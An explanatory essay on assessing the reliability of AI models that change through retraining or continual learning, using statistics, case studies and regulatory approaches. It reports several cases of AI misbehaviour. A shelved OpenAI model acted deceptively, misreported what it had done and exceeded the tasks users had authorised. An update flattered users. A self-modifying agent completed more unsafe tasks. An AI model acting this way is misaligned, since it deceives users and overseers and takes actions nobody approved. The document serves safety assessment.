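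This argument doesn't excuse every failure that users discover. OpenAI could have caught the flattering update before release, since its own testers had doubts and a suitable test existed.

The main objection to gradual release is that users still have to experience failures before the developer can discover them. A slower release reduces the number of people affected, but not to zero. Suppose a developer recognises the one-in-a-million failure only after three people have encountered it, and then needs five days to fix it. After a full release, about 50 more people will encounter it during those five days. If only 1 percent of users have the new version, the developer will need about a month to see three cases, but the repair period will add only half a case on average.

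It also matters whether those people agreed to take the risk. OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch. That is a reasonable way to find clumsy or irritating answers. But children getting off a school bus haven't volunteered to test a Waymo car, and someone having delusions may not be able to judge the risk of talking to a new chatbot. Volunteers may also use a model differently from the people it is most likely to harm.

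*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a stricter form of gradual release that Bishop and colleagues developed for driverless cars. The company first runs the cars on a small scale, then uses their safe operation as evidence for expanding. A company that retrains its cars every week would have trouble using this method, because each new version makes the evidence from the previous one less relevant.

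### Models that learn while people use them

A model that could learn from its own mistakes might not have to wait for the developer's next update. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups working on versions of this idea. They hope to turn each failure into a lasting correction and to avoid paying for a model to reread the same documents in every session. They also want models to learn expert judgement that is hard to write down as rules.

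These methods were only partly in use by 2026. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reports that providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. Cursor's five-hour cycle is much faster, but its updates are still made centrally and tested before release. Gradient Flow expects businesses to adopt systems that save memories or revise their own instructions first, because a person can inspect and reverse the changes. It expects routine changes to the weights to take longer, since businesses will want protection against bad data, forgetting and privacy leaks.

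Experiments with learning in the weights are still small. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. Varied examples did more than repetition to help the models use a new fact in unfamiliar questions. Varied examples had also helped in Sokoban. Some facts that the models no longer used correctly still affected the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, so the training hadn't always erased them.

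Safety is a more serious problem. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety whether agents changed their weights, memories, tools or working procedures. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, completed 39.5 percent of unsafe tasks before modifying itself and 55.3 percent afterward. In other experiments, agents became easier to attack after gaining experience only on harmless tasks. Saved memories may be easier to reverse than new weights, but someone must first notice that they have made the agent less safe.

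If models learned while in use, developers would probably have to organise fewer updates. But each time a model changed its own weights would be another round of retraining, possibly with less testing than before. Learning in use also wouldn't help much with rare failures if each copy learned only from its own user, because somebody who uses an assistant 1,000 times a year would encounter a one-in-a-million failure about once in 1,000 years. Pooling the lessons from all users would solve this, but developers would then have a shared update to test again.

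*In-Cell Learning* partly addresses the testing problem with a method that lets a model's weights change without changing the compressed file the developer released. The paper proves that training can't move the weights outside the permitted range. But if the model has learned anything, some of its answers have changed, so the unchanged file doesn't show that the old test results still apply.

Learning during use seems best suited to information that comes up often in one place, such as a company's refund policy, because the system gets plenty of practice and people can correct it quickly.

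### Counting failures instead of updates

The number of updates a model gets depends on how many people use it, how carefully the developer looks for failures and how many fixes go into each release. Suppose a small company's assistant fails once in 10,000 uses and has a million uses a week, while a popular assistant fails once in 100,000 uses and has 100 million. The popular assistant is ten times as reliable but produces 1,000 failures a week, compared with 100 for the small company's, so its developer may well release more fixes.

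Failures per use is a better measure because it accounts for this difference. The developer should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can intervene when nothing is wrong or fail to intervene in an emergency. They show that if the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make the monitor look much safer than it is. They recommend recording the software version, the input and the driving conditions with each decision, where practical.

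After a fix, the developer also needs to know how often the same failure recurs. Outsiders couldn't calculate that rate for Waymo's school-bus violations. The developer must test the model on new cases, because it may have learned the old ones from its training data.

Testing whether a failure recurs after retraining can take few prompts when the developer knows how to provoke it. If the old model failed on half of one type of prompt, about 60 new prompts of that type without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below 5 percent. If the developer can only wait for a failure that used to occur once in 100,000 uses, showing a reduction of at least 90 percent with the same confidence takes about 3 million uses without a recurrence.

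Averages also hide whether a model gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency:

$$C = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} s_t\,(1-s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. An agent that always completes the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two scores 1. An agent that completes each task 80 percent of the time scores 0.36, although both succeed 80 percent of the time on average. A user can learn which two tasks not to give the consistent agent. The inconsistent agent could fail any task, and has only a 33 percent chance of completing the same task five times in a row.

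The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of tasks, GAIA, covered general work such as web research, and the other, τ-bench, simulated customer service. The researchers combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) into one score. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined score improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible gains on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

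More encouragingly, newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left rule violations out of the combined score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time but causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

The study included only 26 customer-service tasks because the researchers excluded 24 others with known errors. They used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and they didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. Five attempts are enough to reveal large inconsistencies, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in five.

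Outcome consistency must be high when an agent's average success rate is close to 100 percent, which partly supports the objection that reliability will follow once models become capable enough. If the average success rate is $a$, the consistency score can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, so an agent with 99 percent accuracy must score at least 0.96. But that agent still fails once in 100 attempts on average, which would be unacceptable for many unsupervised tasks.

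### Three million trials without a failure

To claim that failures are very rare, a developer needs a long record without any. If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

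Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the $3/n$ limit applied earlier to OpenAI's agent. To claim fewer than one failure in a million, a developer therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials, and if two occur, about 6.3 million.

A popular chat assistant handles 3 million conversations quickly, but somebody has to check the answers. At one minute per conversation, checking them would take 25 people about a year. An automated checker would be faster, but if it caught only half of the failures, finding no failures in those conversations would support an upper limit on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one in a million.

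The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so results from a developer's own test prompts may not apply to customers. Even in real use, answers within the same conversation may not be independent. Suppose the 3 million trials come from 30,000 conversations with 100 answers each, and the model either handles a whole conversation well or fails throughout. The developer then has only 30,000 independent trials, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000.

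Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be related, a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible reason is that an unbroken run of successes may mean the tests keep repeating much the same situation.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system has run for a period $t_0$ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another period $t$ without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. By this formula, a system that has run for three months without a failure has only an even chance of running for another three without one.

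### What a retrained model inherits from the old one

A retrained model has no reliability record of its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same software version as the claim they support. It describes carrying over data from earlier versions of machine-learning components as probably infeasible, because people can't explain the models well enough. Under that rule, a developer that released a new version every five hours would have to check 600,000 trials an hour to support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate for each version.

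Discarding the whole record seems too strict when most of the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving it partial credit. In their example, the same car goes from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before the change count as about 120 new ones. They say retraining also puts old evidence in doubt, but they leave software changes for future work, so the ratio for a retrained model could be quite different.

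To carry over some of the record, a developer needs good reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what this belief is worth. If the old system fails with a known probability $p_{\text{old}}$ and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

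$$1-c(1-p_{\text{old}})$$

With $p_{\text{old}}=0.001$ and $c=0.9$, the limit is about 10 percent, or 100 times the old rate. It is this high because the calculation allows for a 10 percent chance that the new system is worse and assumes that a worse system always fails. Even a few successful trials make that assumption much less plausible.

The table shows a similar case, in which the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The last column is for an assessor who ignores the old system and initially considers every failure rate equally likely.

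| Failure-free trials of the new system | Highest expected failure rate, using the old record | Expected failure rate, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps a great deal at first but has stopped helping by 1,000 trials. The middle column can't fall below 0.1 percent because the assessor has no firm evidence that the old system was better than that. Unlike the last column, the middle column gives a worst case, so the last row doesn't mean that the old record does harm.

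A developer also needs evidence that the retrained model really is no worse. One approach starts from a simple inequality:

$$P(\text{new version fails}) \le P(\text{old version fails}) + P(\text{new version fails where the old one worked})$$

The last term is the rate of regressions. To estimate it, the developer can run the new version on logged inputs that the old one handled correctly. Where both versions give the same answer, that answer has already been judged correct. If the answers differ on 2 percent of 3 million inputs, reviewers have to check only 60,000 answers. If they find no regressions, the regression rate is below one in a million with 95 percent confidence. If the old version's failure rate was also below one in a million with 95 percent confidence, the new version's failure rate is below two in a million with at least 90 percent confidence.

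Comparing the old and new versions of a model on logged inputs works best for short answers, such as a category or a decision to brake. A retrained chat assistant will often phrase the same advice differently, so reviewers might have to read almost every response. The logged inputs also have to be absent from the new training data and still represent current use. In a long conversation, the user's later messages depend on what the old version said, so replaying them may not show how the new version would have behaved.

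### Rules for models that change after approval

Regulators already use "no worse" arguments for other products. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. They also cite the American approval procedure for many medical devices, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

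The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices that use AI in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits routine retraining, for example on scans from additional hospitals. An unexpected failure may need a change that the plan doesn't cover, and if that change is significant, it normally needs a new review.

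The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. A change can count as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

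Both sets of rules let a regulator or assessor examine the process for changing a model without fully reviewing every small update. The value of this approach depends on the tests in the plan. If those tests contain no rare cases, a manufacturer could follow the plan exactly and still release an update that handles such cases worse than the previous version did.

Car-safety standards also treat approval as an ongoing task. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that a manufacturer's case for an automated vehicle's safety should cover future releases as well as the current one. The manufacturer would monitor safety indicators while the vehicle is in use and update the case when the indicators no longer support it.

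### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had found a regression in the model. The model was due for release in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task users had authorised without checking with them.

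Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The report doesn't identify the evaluations or give the size of the differences. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persistent enough to overcome obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits.

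OpenAI could have released the model to a small group and repaired it as problems appeared. That might have revealed failures that can be found only in use, but it was little reason to release a model that OpenAI already knew had a serious failure. An agent that exceeds its authority can harm people who never chose to use it, and an inaccurate report of its actions would make the harm harder to notice.

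The decision to shelve the model shows that pre-release tests can catch a regression and stop a launch, which they failed to do with the flattering update of April 2025. It doesn't show how many rarer failures the same tests would miss. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 in November, but the release doesn't show whether further training had fixed the shelved model.
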